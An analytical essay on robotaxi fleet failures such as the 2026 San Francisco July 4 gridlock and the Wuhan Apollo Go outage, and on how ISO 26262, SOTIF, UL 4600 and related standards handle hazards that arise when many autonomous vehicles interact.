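More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks in 2026. Dozens of Waymos were stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that more than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours and that the gridlock trapped city shuttle buses. Some people were stuck behind robotaxis for over three hours.

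Waymo blamed extreme congestion. It also confirmed that some of its cars had run out of battery in the traffic, but did not say how many (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Waymo's employees and the local authorities took several hours to move the cars out of the way (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

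Flat batteries could easily start a vicious circle. An electric robotaxi uses power for its computers and sensors even when it is standing still. If it stands long enough, its battery runs flat and it blocks the cars behind it, which drain their own batteries during the longer wait. It is not known whether this happened on a large scale that night.

Other explanations come from people outside Waymo:

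- Many people in the area lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once anyway.
- Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED of situations in which Waymos travel in a long line, the first one doesn't know what to do, and the rest stop behind it.
- Uber blamed Waymo for obstructing a few key roads. It told city supervisors that 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm, about twice as bad as on a busy air-show Saturday the previous October.

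Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure shows that traffic was slow but not why. The president of the Board of Supervisors wants the state to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events, but called them only one part of a "stew of bad things". Koopman and Gebler offered informed comment rather than the findings of an investigation.

The result of the test depends on which explanation is right. A flat battery is not an interaction hazard in itself, because a single AV that runs out of charge in a jam of human drivers can block a narrow road. It becomes part of one if other robotaxis, all driving as designed, kept the car standing until its battery was empty. A shortage of assistants passes the test for the same reason as in December. Gebler's line of cars passes if it takes the whole line to close the road, since other drivers can often get around one stopped car but not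 around twenty. The Waymos that drove over lit fireworks that night clearly fail, because each would have done so alone.

Waymo's remedies for the December failures concerned dark traffic lights, so they could do little about crowds or empty batteries. Taking the cars off the road in time would prevent all of these failures. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm on 18 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). But suspending service does more harm as more people depend on robotaxis. In ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith gives the example of an emergency-room technician who has to get to the hospital.

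### One defect in many cars

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. Waymo updated its entire fleet by 12 January 2024 and filed a recall the following month.

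The two collisions are a correlated failure, meaning that the cars failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Suppose the software makes an error that causes a collision in one out of 1,000 encounters with a towed vehicle. If two cars failed independently, both would crash in one case out of a million. But two cars with the same software that meet the same truck in the same position will probably make the same mistake, so the chance that both crash is nearer to one in 1,000.

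This fault, like the program that ignores faded stop signs, is not an interaction hazard, because either car would have hit the pickup even if the other had not been there. A shared fault leads to an interaction hazard when many cars respond to it as designed, for instance by stopping, and the harm grows faster than the number of cars. The harm can grow this way when the cars stop in the same street or need the same recovery crew.

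Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had such clusters before it closed. In August 2023, about ten of its cars stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a festival for overloading the mobile network. These clusters are slow to clear because a police officer, who could wave on ten human drivers in seconds, may have to call the company about ten empty cars. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), slides from the same month, the City & County of San Francisco observes that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot are much faster than the substitutes AVs offer.

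The largest of these stoppages reported outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Robotaxis from Apollo Go, which the technology company Baidu runs, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the failure triggered safety stops, some of which stranded passengers on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions. Police reported no injuries. Online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

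A car that stops in an expressway lane is dangerous even if it is the only robotaxi in the city, so a fleet-wide failure isn't needed to explain the collisions. It may help explain why passengers were stranded for hours, because 100 cars might have needed rescuing at once, but the number of crews Baidu had available wasn't reported.

The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", which barely narrows down the cause. The cars might have lost access to a central server or received a faulty update, but both are guesses. If they depended on one server, a safety case that treats their failures as independent would badly underestimate the chance of a mass stoppage.

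### Waymo's crash record

Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. In August 2026 it reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. These are the company's own comparisons, but even a much smaller reduction would prevent many serious injuries in a fleet that drives over four million miles a week.

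By comparison, the recorded harm from stalled fleets consists of a delayed ambulance, two delayed responses to fires, some minor collisions and many hours of lost time. None of the accounts of the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan reports a serious injury. This harm is too small to show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation, which reasonably concludes that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new ones, including disruption of emergency responses.

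A crash rate is nevertheless poor evidence about interaction hazards. It leaves out harm that occurs without a crash, such as the ambulance's delay. It also averages over millions of miles, most of them on days when few cars need help at the same time. The hypothetical fleet of 800 cars could run for years with about 7 assistants busy, and its crash record would not show that a blackout could leave 600 of them stopped.

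The record also comes from smaller fleets than the ones it is used to justify. Waymo had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and nearly 4,000 in August. If the number of assistants and the rate of requests per car had stayed the same, each assistant would have had about a third more requests to handle, even if every car drove as safely as before.

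## How ISO 26262 and SOTIF treat other vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and SOTIF with inadequate design. The Waymos that waited at dark junctions in San Francisco had not malfunctioned, and neither had the cruise-control cars that amplified a slowdown, so SOTIF is the more relevant standard for both. Under either standard, engineers treat other vehicles mainly as part of the surroundings in which their own vehicle has to be safe.

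### The steps of ISO 26262

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) places the search for hazards in an early stage called the concept phase. For a team developing an automatic braking system, the steps are roughly these:

1. Item definition: the team describes the system, its functions and its boundary.
2. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA): the team asks how each function could go wrong, pairs each malfunction with driving situations, and rates the resulting hazardous events. In one such event, the car brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway.
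3. Safety goals: the team sets a goal for each event that needs one, for example that the car must not brake hard without a valid request.
4. Functional safety requirements: the team breaks each goal down and assigns the parts to components. The brake controller might have to ignore a request that only one of two sensors supports.
5. Verification: reviewers check that the goals cover the hazardous events and that the requirements achieve the goals.

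The boundary in step 1 usually encloses a system in one vehicle. In *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture*, Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues (2021) quote the standard's definition of an item as a system or combination of systems that "implements a function or part of a function at the vehicle level".

In step 2, the team rates each hazardous event on three scales:

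| Level | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
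| 4 | (not used) | High probability | (not used) |

The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the team must guard against the event. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the rule to a sum of the three ratings, provided none is zero. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, half get no ASIL and only one gets a D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that goes off by mistake under ASIL D and the failure of both rear lights under ASIL A.

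The ISO 26262 hazard analysis starts from a malfunction. ISO states that the concept phase does not address nominal performance, which is how a system performs when nothing is wrong with it. A cruise control that overreacts because its designers tuned it that way is therefore excluded before hazards are rated.

### Unintended braking in front of an AV

Take the car that brakes hard for no reason, with another vehicle close behind. A collision at motorway speed can kill, so the severity is S3. Cars on busy roads nearly always have someone behind them, so the exposure is E4. The ASIL then depends on how well the follower can avoid the collision:

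| Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

If the follower is a human driver, the manufacturer can collect evidence by putting a sample of ordinary drivers behind a test car that brakes without warning and counting how many stop in time. The results will remain informative for years, because human reaction times hardly change.

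Suppose the following vehicle is another company's AV. ISO (2018) defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include people near the vehicle. A human driver behind would count, but a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no such person. A strict reading of the definition therefore leaves only C3, and so ASIL D, even if the robotaxi brakes faster than any human.

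Analysts have not settled on one controllability rating for driverless vehicles. In a study of automated vehicles in a convoy, Kochanthara and colleagues gave the vehicles behind the leader the lowest controllability rating, C3, because no driver could take over. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that carry out HARA, includes a simple rule-based method that assigns C2 when no driver is present. That difference alone changes an event's ASIL by one level. Both ratings are based on the absence of a driver rather than on measurements of how a particular AV responds when a car brakes in front of it.

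A manufacturer could also argue for C1 on the grounds that AVs react quickly. This would take evidence about the AV's time gap, reaction delay and braking. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if its time gap is at least as long as its reaction delay. An AV with a gap of 1.2 seconds and a delay of 0.5 seconds therefore stops in time, but one with a gap of 0.8 seconds and a delay of 0.99 seconds, the longest in the commercial cruise-control tests, does not. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², the follower also needs another 13 metres at 25 m/s.

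Only the follower's manufacturer knows these figures, and it can change the first two with a software update. ISO 26262 has requirements for the relations between customers and suppliers, but they don't cover two companies whose cars only meet on the road. It is therefore prudent for the first manufacturer to assume C3. This makes development more expensive, but the rating no longer depends on a competitor's software.

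### Exposure when the AV share changes

Exposure is harder to fix in this way, because it depends on how narrowly the team describes the situation. "A vehicle close behind" is E4 on most roads. Exposure to "three AVs in a row close behind", a situation that matters for amplification, depends on the AV share, the fraction of vehicles on the road that are AVs. If AVs are spread randomly through traffic and make up 5% of it, the chance that the next three vehicles are all AVs is one in 8,000 (0.05³). At a share of 50%, it is one in eight.

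The situation becomes a thousand times more common, even though the car is the same. If the exposure rises from E2 to E4, an event with S3 and C3 moves from ASIL B to ASIL D. A team that completes its HARA before release and never revisits it keeps the old rating.

Assuming that AVs are spread randomly across the city is also optimistic, because robotaxis from one company share depots and busy pick-up points and so meet far more often than expected from their citywide share. The relevant figure is how often AVs meet on the roads where the item will drive, and a manufacturer knows this only for its own fleet.

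A rule that assigns exposure by type of road misses all of this. The rule-based method in *SAFARI* starts from E4 for urban roads and highways and E3 for parking, and it predicted exposure less well than all 18 language-model configurations tested. The models also did poorly on the overall task. The best configuration scored 0.261 on ASIL, where 1 is perfect, which suggests that a team cannot yet leave this judgement to a language model.

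### How SOTIF works

SOTIF addresses hazards that the fault-based analysis does not cover. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe, an assumption SOTIF does not make.

A vehicle that works as designed can cause harm if it has a functional insufficiency, a design weakness that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, where the designers left out or misjudged something, from performance insufficiencies, where the technology cannot do what the design requires. For example, a planner with no rule for narrow streets has an insufficiency of specification, while a camera that cannot detect objects in fog has a performance insufficiency.

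The weakness stays dormant until it is activated by a triggering condition, which is a specific condition in a driving scenario, such as the fog. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a definition of a triggering condition as something external to the ego vehicle, the vehicle under analysis. Other vehicles, such as an AV waiting on the far side of the narrow street, would fit this definition.

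Developers then sort scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the vehicle copes, and the developers know it | Area 2: the developers know of a problem |
| Unknown | Area 4: the vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: a problem that nobody has found |

Developers shrink areas 2 and 3 by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive, and by searching for unknown scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests. They cannot empty area 3, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They compare the result with an acceptance criterion. In a 2021 draft of the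 standard, ISO gave the example of a tolerable accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics.

According to the same work on fleet data, triggering conditions and scenarios are generally not independent, and developers have to account for this when they use exposure in a safety argument. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, multiplying the chance that a car needs help by the chance that the assistants are busy would have badly underestimated the risk.

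### When another company updates its software

Statistical testing samples the traffic present during the test. If the traffic changes, area 3 can grow even though the item is unchanged.

In an invented example, Company A's AV brakes at 8 m/s² when a pedestrian at the kerb suddenly turns towards the road. Company B's AVs drive 1.5 seconds behind other cars, which is 19.5 metres at 13 m/s (47 km/h). In A's road tests, B's cars always stop in time, so A's engineers file the scenario under area 1.

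B then shortens its following distance to 0.5 seconds, or 6.5 metres. Its AVs react in 0.3 seconds and brake at 6 m/s², and its engineers assume that the car ahead will brake no harder than that. If so, a gap of 3.9 metres would be enough, and B's new setting looks safe. But A's car stops in a shorter distance, so B's car would need a gap of 7.4 metres to avoid hitting it. With only 6.5 metres, B's car runs into the back of A's at about 12 km/h.

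Each vehicle met its specification, and the collision comes from incompatible assumptions. For A, a scenario has moved from area 1 to area 3 overnight, because it is now hazardous and A's engineers don't know it. The speed thresholds in *SAFARI* rate a difference of 12 km/h as only S1. But A's fleet will be hit about 1,000 times a year if it drives 10 million kilometres a year, brakes like this once every 1,000 kilometres, and has one of B's AVs close behind in 10% of those cases.

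The 2022 edition of SOTIF added a clause on the operation phase, under which the manufacturer watches for problems after release. A would therefore notice the pattern after the first few collisions. But A cannot test against B's change in advance unless B announces it.

Koopman and Widen object more generally that SOTIF allows for improvement after release but still assumes that developers will have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before release. When a vehicle shares the road with other companies' software, its risk may be acceptable at release and later become unacceptable without any mistake by its developers.

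### Are the two standards enough?

The text of the standards offers considerable support for including other vehicles. In SOTIF's overview of what can cause a hazardous event, ISO lists other road users, communication between vehicles, and foreseeable misuse by other people on the road, and places all of them within the standard's scope. ISO also includes remote assistance if it can lead to a safety hazard. Even ISO 26262 covers the interaction of safety-related electronic systems when they malfunction, and its definition of a cascading failure allows a failure in one item to cause a failure in another.

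Where scenarios are not enough, engineers can define the item more broadly. In *TIGARS*, a project on gaps in the assurance of autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend starting with the whole mobility service, including vehicles, roadside sensors and cloud systems. Engineers would set requirements for the service first, then assign them to each system or component.

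Kochanthara and colleagues tried this with a platoon, in which automated vehicles closely follow a human-driven one. They ran the HARA twice, once with a single vehicle as the item and once with the whole platoon. They applied seven guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each function. For instance, applying "less" to "keep a safe distance" gives the hazard of keeping too short a distance.

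| | Single vehicle as item | Platoon as item |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 9 | 6 |
| Hazards | 31 | 26 |
| Hazardous events | 140 | 200 |
| Functional safety requirements | 16 | 15 |

None of the 15 requirements from the platoon analysis duplicated one from the single-vehicle analysis. For example, a follower has to accelerate in line with the leader, so it may crash if the leader's acceleration sensor fails and the leader transmits a false value. The platoon analysis therefore puts a requirement on a sensor in the leader, which the leader does not need for its own safety because a human is driving it.

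This is good evidence that the choice of item determines which requirements engineers find, but weaker evidence about public roads. All the vehicles belonged to one research project, and four of its system architects drew up the joint design. The vehicles also cooperated by radio, whereas two robotaxis that meet in a street usually do not.

*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) states the opposing view plainly: neither ISO 26262 nor the hazard-analysis techniques usually applied with it were designed with several vehicles in mind. The objections concern three things:

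- The item's boundary: most analyses stop at one vehicle, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a larger item.
- Fault-based reasoning: engineers trace a hazard back to a component that has failed, but in an interaction hazard there need not be one.
- A fixed environment: engineers describe the traffic once, although other companies keep changing it.

MISRA, a consortium of manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, sketched an overall safety argument for personal transport by road in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). The argument has separate claims for the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. MISRA warns that meeting all three may not satisfy the top-level claim, because of emergent properties or because one party has made false assumptions about another's work. No organization is responsible for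 checking this. MISRA considers a service-level contract between the organizations impractical and asks each of them to publish its important assumptions instead. In the example above, B could have published its assumption about braking at 6 m/s², and A could have warned B.

Koopman and Widen also doubt that a team developing one AV has the resources to analyse every hazard in the surrounding system. They prefer to constrain the AV's behaviour, for instance by requiring it to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine approaches with its siren on.

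### Testing both answers on amplification

In the worked example on string stability, each following car in the line enlarges a speed swing by up to 12%. With one car as the item, this hazard is outside the scope of ISO 26262 because nothing has malfunctioned.

Whether behaviour counts as a malfunction depends on where the item's boundary is drawn. As Koopman and Widen summarize the standard, malfunctioning behaviour includes "unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent". If the item is the whole line of cars, and the engineers intend the line to damp disturbances, then a growing wave is a malfunction even though every car works as designed. A fault tree that covers only broken components would still omit the cause, so the engineers must also ask whether the cars' settings are right. This is feasible for a platoon that one company operates, but not for a line of strangers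 on a motorway, because nobody holds the design intent for that line.

SOTIF does better with a single vehicle, provided that the team considers traffic both ahead of and behind the AV. When the AV is at the back of a line of cars, the triggering condition is a sudden, large slowdown ahead, and the team has to show that the AV copes with it. When the AV is near the front, it may pass on a slightly larger slowdown than it receives. The SOTIF definitions are less helpful in this second case because they tie a hazard to hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, while the AV keeps a safe distance throughout and the danger arises some twenty cars behind it.

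The team can still adopt "never amplifies a change in speed" as an acceptance criterion without coordinating with other manufacturers. SOTIF therefore lets a manufacturer cover the hazard of amplification but does not clearly require it to.

### Testing both answers on blocking

Suppose two AVs meet in a street wide enough for only one, with an ambulance behind them. Each waits for the other, as its designers intended, so ISO 26262 again excludes the hazard when the item is one AV. If one company makes both AVs, it could define the pair as the item and apply the guide word "no" to the function "let one vehicle through". An analyst might rate the standstill S3 because the patient may die, C3 because the ambulance crew cannot easily move an AV, and E1 because the coincidence is rare. These ratings add up to 7, which gives ASIL A.

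Under SOTIF, the missing tie-break is an insufficiency of specification, and the other waiting AV is the triggering condition. Once someone has identified the scenario, it belongs to area 2 (known hazardous scenarios), and the company can test two copies of its own AV against each other. Whether the team identifies it depends partly on what they regard as hazardous. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes the standard's terms as circular because hazardous behaviour is defined in terms of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which are themselves defined in terms of hazardous behaviour. A team could therefore classify a standstill as poor service and not analyse it further.

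An AV from another company is a harder case because its rule is unknown. A fixed rule for going first may clash with that rule, but a random one can work without any agreement. Suppose the AV picks one of five waiting times at random, then creeps forward unless the other AV has started. The chance that both start together is at most one in five, however the other AV chooses its moment. If both stop and try again after each clash, the chance of three clashes in a row is at most one in 125.

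Random waiting preserves more of the scenario approach than its critics might expect, but the argument must still assume that the other AV will stop for a vehicle already in the gap. Most road users do, and a manufacturer can defend that assumption far more easily than a guess about how a competitor's AV breaks ties. Random waiting also cannot free two AVs that have already met nose to nose with cars behind them, because one of them has to reverse and may have no room.

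Scenarios therefore work when a vehicle can protect itself against whatever other vehicles may plausibly do. They would have worked even for the San Francisco backlog, since a tester could have cut off one car's remote assistance and watched what it did at a dark junction. They fail when safety depends on several vehicles making matching choices. Widening the item to include those vehicles helps, but only if someone has authority over all of them.

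The two standards thus allow more analysis than the critics' three objections suggest, but they do not require it. Koopman and Widen point out that companies whose main aim is compliance have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading costs least. For interaction hazards, that reading limits the item to the vehicle itself and assumes that the surrounding traffic never changes.

### The next editions and ISO/PAS 8800

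The third edition of ISO 26262 and the next edition of SOTIF were both working drafts in the summer of 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) predicted the third edition for 2027. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training and consulting firm Omnex, now gives the second quarter of 2028. The same timetable puts the formal draft of the next SOTIF edition at the end of 2028, so publication will come later.

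The published scope statements of those drafts still set the boundary at the individual vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the draft vocabulary for the third edition, refers to systems "installed in series production road vehicles". ISO still describes SOTIF in terms of the intended functionality "at the vehicle level". The committees may add guidance on several vehicles in the main text. Omnex lists five gaps that the ISO 26262 committees should address, including the validation of machine learning and the completeness of scenarios. The list omits joint behaviour, although a serious attempt at complete scenarios would have to include other AVs.

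In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which deals with functions that a vehicle has learned from data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard because it needs less consensus. It fills a gap, since *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover the functional insufficiencies of AI components, which fall within the scope of SOTIF. According to UL Solutions, the third edition of ISO 26262 will have to align with ISO/PAS 8800 and with ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems.

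ISO/PAS 8800 extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and SOTIF to AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the component from what the vehicle needs, manage the training and test data through a separate life cycle, build an argument that the component is safe, and monitor it after release.

The attention to data is the most useful part for interaction hazards. A planner trained on recordings of human traffic may have learned to rely on the other driver slowing down at a narrow gap. If the other vehicle runs the same planner, it may never slow down. A manufacturer that has to show its data represent the intended traffic has a reason to record how many AVs the data contain, whose they are and which software they ran. It can then treat a rise in the share of AVs in traffic as a sign that the data are out of date.

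Learned planners also make it harder to compare two vehicles. In the doorway example, an inspector with both specifications could see that the tie-break rules clashed. A neural network may contain no written rule to compare, so the manufacturers would have to test their vehicles together, in simulation or on a track.

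## UL 4600 and the team of vehicles as one item

Neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF clearly requires developers to analyse several vehicles together. The first sentence of the scope of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), includes vehicles that are "individual or part of a team such as a platoon". A robotaxi fleet with a shared dispatcher and remote staff is arguably such a team, so a company could write a single safety case for all its cars.

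The first edition of UL 4600 appeared in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. The third, in March 2023, added the passage on teams, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). The third edition was still the latest in June 2026, although Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, had expected an update every year or two.

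### How the standard works

UL 4600 contains criteria for a safety case, not for a vehicle. It sets no pass mark for safety or acceptable level of risk, and it prescribes no technology. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, topics the developer has to consider. Some are mandatory and others only recommended. According to Koopman and Widen, one highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all the item's hazards, whereas car makers usually judge each hazard separately. The sum will include an interaction hazard only if somebody has thought of it, and UL warns that its lists are not exhaustive.

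A developer can exclude a topic from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. UL (2023) gives the example of an AV that was never meant to drive in snow but could encounter it unexpectedly. In the safety case, the developer argues that the AV can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the town where it operates for occasional in-lane stops to be acceptable.

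This argument is sensible for one car, which would seldom stop because snow is rare. But snow falls on the whole fleet at once, and 300 cars that stop in their lanes on the same afternoon could close a city centre.

UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. In the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical content. The assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard, but not what the case contains, so a rival cannot learn from it what following distance the AV assumes.

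Conforming to UL 4600 does not prove that an AV is safe. UL calls its own requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. As Koopman and Widen summarize the standard's definitions, "safe" means that the item's remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, so the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and then argues that the AV stays within that limit.

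### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) so that a safety case stays current after release. An SPI is a quantity measured during operation to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

The invented case for a left turn assumed that oncoming vehicles do not speed up sharply once the AV has begun to turn. If its author allows for one exception in 10,000 turns, a suitable SPI is the number of turns in which an oncoming vehicle accelerates at more than, say, 2 m/s².

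A fleet that makes 50,000 such turns a day should record about five exceptions. If it records 15, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce 15 or more in a day only about once in 12 years. One of the safety case's premises then no longer holds, even if nobody has been harmed. A single test car that makes 50 turns a day would record only about one exception every 200 days, so a large fleet is much better at detecting changes in how others drive.

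Waymo's safety team calls this type of indicator leading, because it detects a danger before any harm occurs, and calls a collision count lagging (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*). Leading indicators are especially valuable for interaction hazards, which a crash record can miss.

### One fleet, two items

In UL 4600, the "item" includes infrastructure, services and support processes if the vehicle's safety relies on them. It also includes route planning in the cloud. For a team, the developer can define the item as one member or as the whole team, provided that the team design does not reduce the safety of any one vehicle.

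The questions a developer asks depend on whether the item is one car or the fleet. UL includes within its scope, for example, a fire where the traffic signals are out, a crowd fills the street, and injured people at the exits call robotaxis to take them to hospital. A developer who treats one car as the item asks whether it can cope with the crowd and the fire hoses. Treating the fleet as the item means the developer also has to ask whether the cars converging on those exits will leave room for the fire engines.

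The difference is easier to calculate when traffic signals fail. This example uses the same invented fleet of 800 cars and 20 assistants. In a blackout, each car sends six requests per hour of driving, and the assistants together can answer 1,200 an hour. The company wants to keep the load at or below 900 requests an hour to leave some slack.

| | One car as the item | The fleet as the item |
|---|---|---|
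| Inside the item | The car and the remote assistance it relies on | All 800 cars, the assistants, the dispatcher and the recovery crews |
| Main claim | The car crosses a dark junction with acceptable risk | A blackout does not leave the fleet blocking the streets |
| Claim about help | The car gets an answer within about a minute | Every car gets an answer within about a minute |
| The 900 requests an hour | An assumption about the other 799 cars | A claim that the company has to support |
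| Evidence | Recorded crossings, track tests with the lights off, past response times | Simulated blackouts with the whole fleet, and rehearsals with the assistants and the dispatcher |

Widening the item turns an assumption into a claim that needs evidence. The company could support the claim with a rule that only 150 cars may drive in a blacked-out area, since 150 × 6 = 900. The dispatcher would send the other 650 to the kerb.

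The rule works only if the dispatcher acts quickly. After five minutes, about 240 cars are standing in the street, and the assistants need at least another 12 minutes to answer them all. Testing a single car would not produce these figures.

The team design must not make any one vehicle less safe, which also rules out some shortcuts. The company could clear its backlog by letting every car that has waited two minutes cross without an answer. Fewer cars would block the streets, and the total risk might fall, but the passengers in those cars would face more risk, so the company still needs a claim about each car.

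UL 4600 only partly covers the people in this system. It does not cover whether a human can safely drive or supervise an AV from a distance. Assistants who only answer questions have what UL calls a non-driving role. The safety case must identify their contribution, but the standard does not specify how to ensure that they perform it well. The item seems to include the length of their queue, as a matter of capacity, but largely excludes their judgement about an unfamiliar junction.

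Neither definition of the item covers a rival company's cars in practice. A company cannot set requirements for a rival's cars, inspect their software or order them to pull over, so they remain part of the environment. The item does include "other factors" that materially affect its safety, and read literally, that phrase could cover every vehicle on the road.

Suppose a second company has to park 400 cars in the same blackout, and the area has 900 free spaces. Either company's plan works alone, but together they need 1,050 spaces, so 150 cars would have to stop in traffic. Each company can present good evidence for its plan, because both have counted the same 900 spaces.

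### Acceptance criteria for one vehicle

Widening the item to include the fleet achieves little if the company still judges the fleet by a criterion made for a single car. A collision rate is such a criterion, even when calculated for the whole fleet, because it averages what the cars do individually. One measure that does describe the fleet is the number of cars stopped in the same district at the same time.

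ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) is a specification for building and supporting the safety case of an automated driving system. ISO describes that system as "integrated in a road vehicle", which limits the system to one vehicle. The examples in the specification's section on risk acceptance include a quantitative risk balance, and in a later example, the system is validated by computing collision rates. No heading in either place mentions a criterion for a fleet or for traffic.

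One section of ISO/TS 5083 covers what the developer assumes about the world outside the driving system, such as how a robotaxi service is organized, and another covers confirming those outside aspects. The capacity of remote assistance would fit there. ISO listed the document for revision in December 2025, eight months after publication, so its committee has an opportunity to add criteria for fleets.

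*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes taking the structure of the argument from UL 4600 and the risk criteria and validation metrics from ISO/TS 5083. A company that did this could define the item as its whole fleet and still assess it with criteria designed for one vehicle.

Lawmakers may reinforce that habit. A US bill on autonomous trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers to present a safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement, manufacturers would have to show that a vehicle with an automated driving system is at least as safe as one without. A truck could meet this requirement and still amplify slowdowns on the motorway.

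### Waymo's method and release criteria

Waymo defines its item more broadly. Favarò and colleagues base the safety case on the entire ride-hailing service, including dispatch, roadside assistance and remote assistance. They reason that a company with a fleet can only do a thorough assessment at that level.

The 2023 method sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the AV drives, such as driving too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards arise because the AV works within a larger operation. A backlog of requests would belong in this third group.

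The method gives detailed acceptance criteria only for behavioural hazards. It classifies each criterion by five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, what role the AV played in the conflict, which driving ability is under test, whether the AV is working normally, and whether the criterion concerns single events or totals.

The second dimension fits interaction hazards badly. It treats the AV as either the initiator, which first does something surprising that another road user has to respond to, or the responder. When two AVs wait for each other at a narrow gap, neither has done anything surprising, so neither role applies. The last dimension does not cover this case either, because its totals are rates over many events and do not describe what several cars do jointly.

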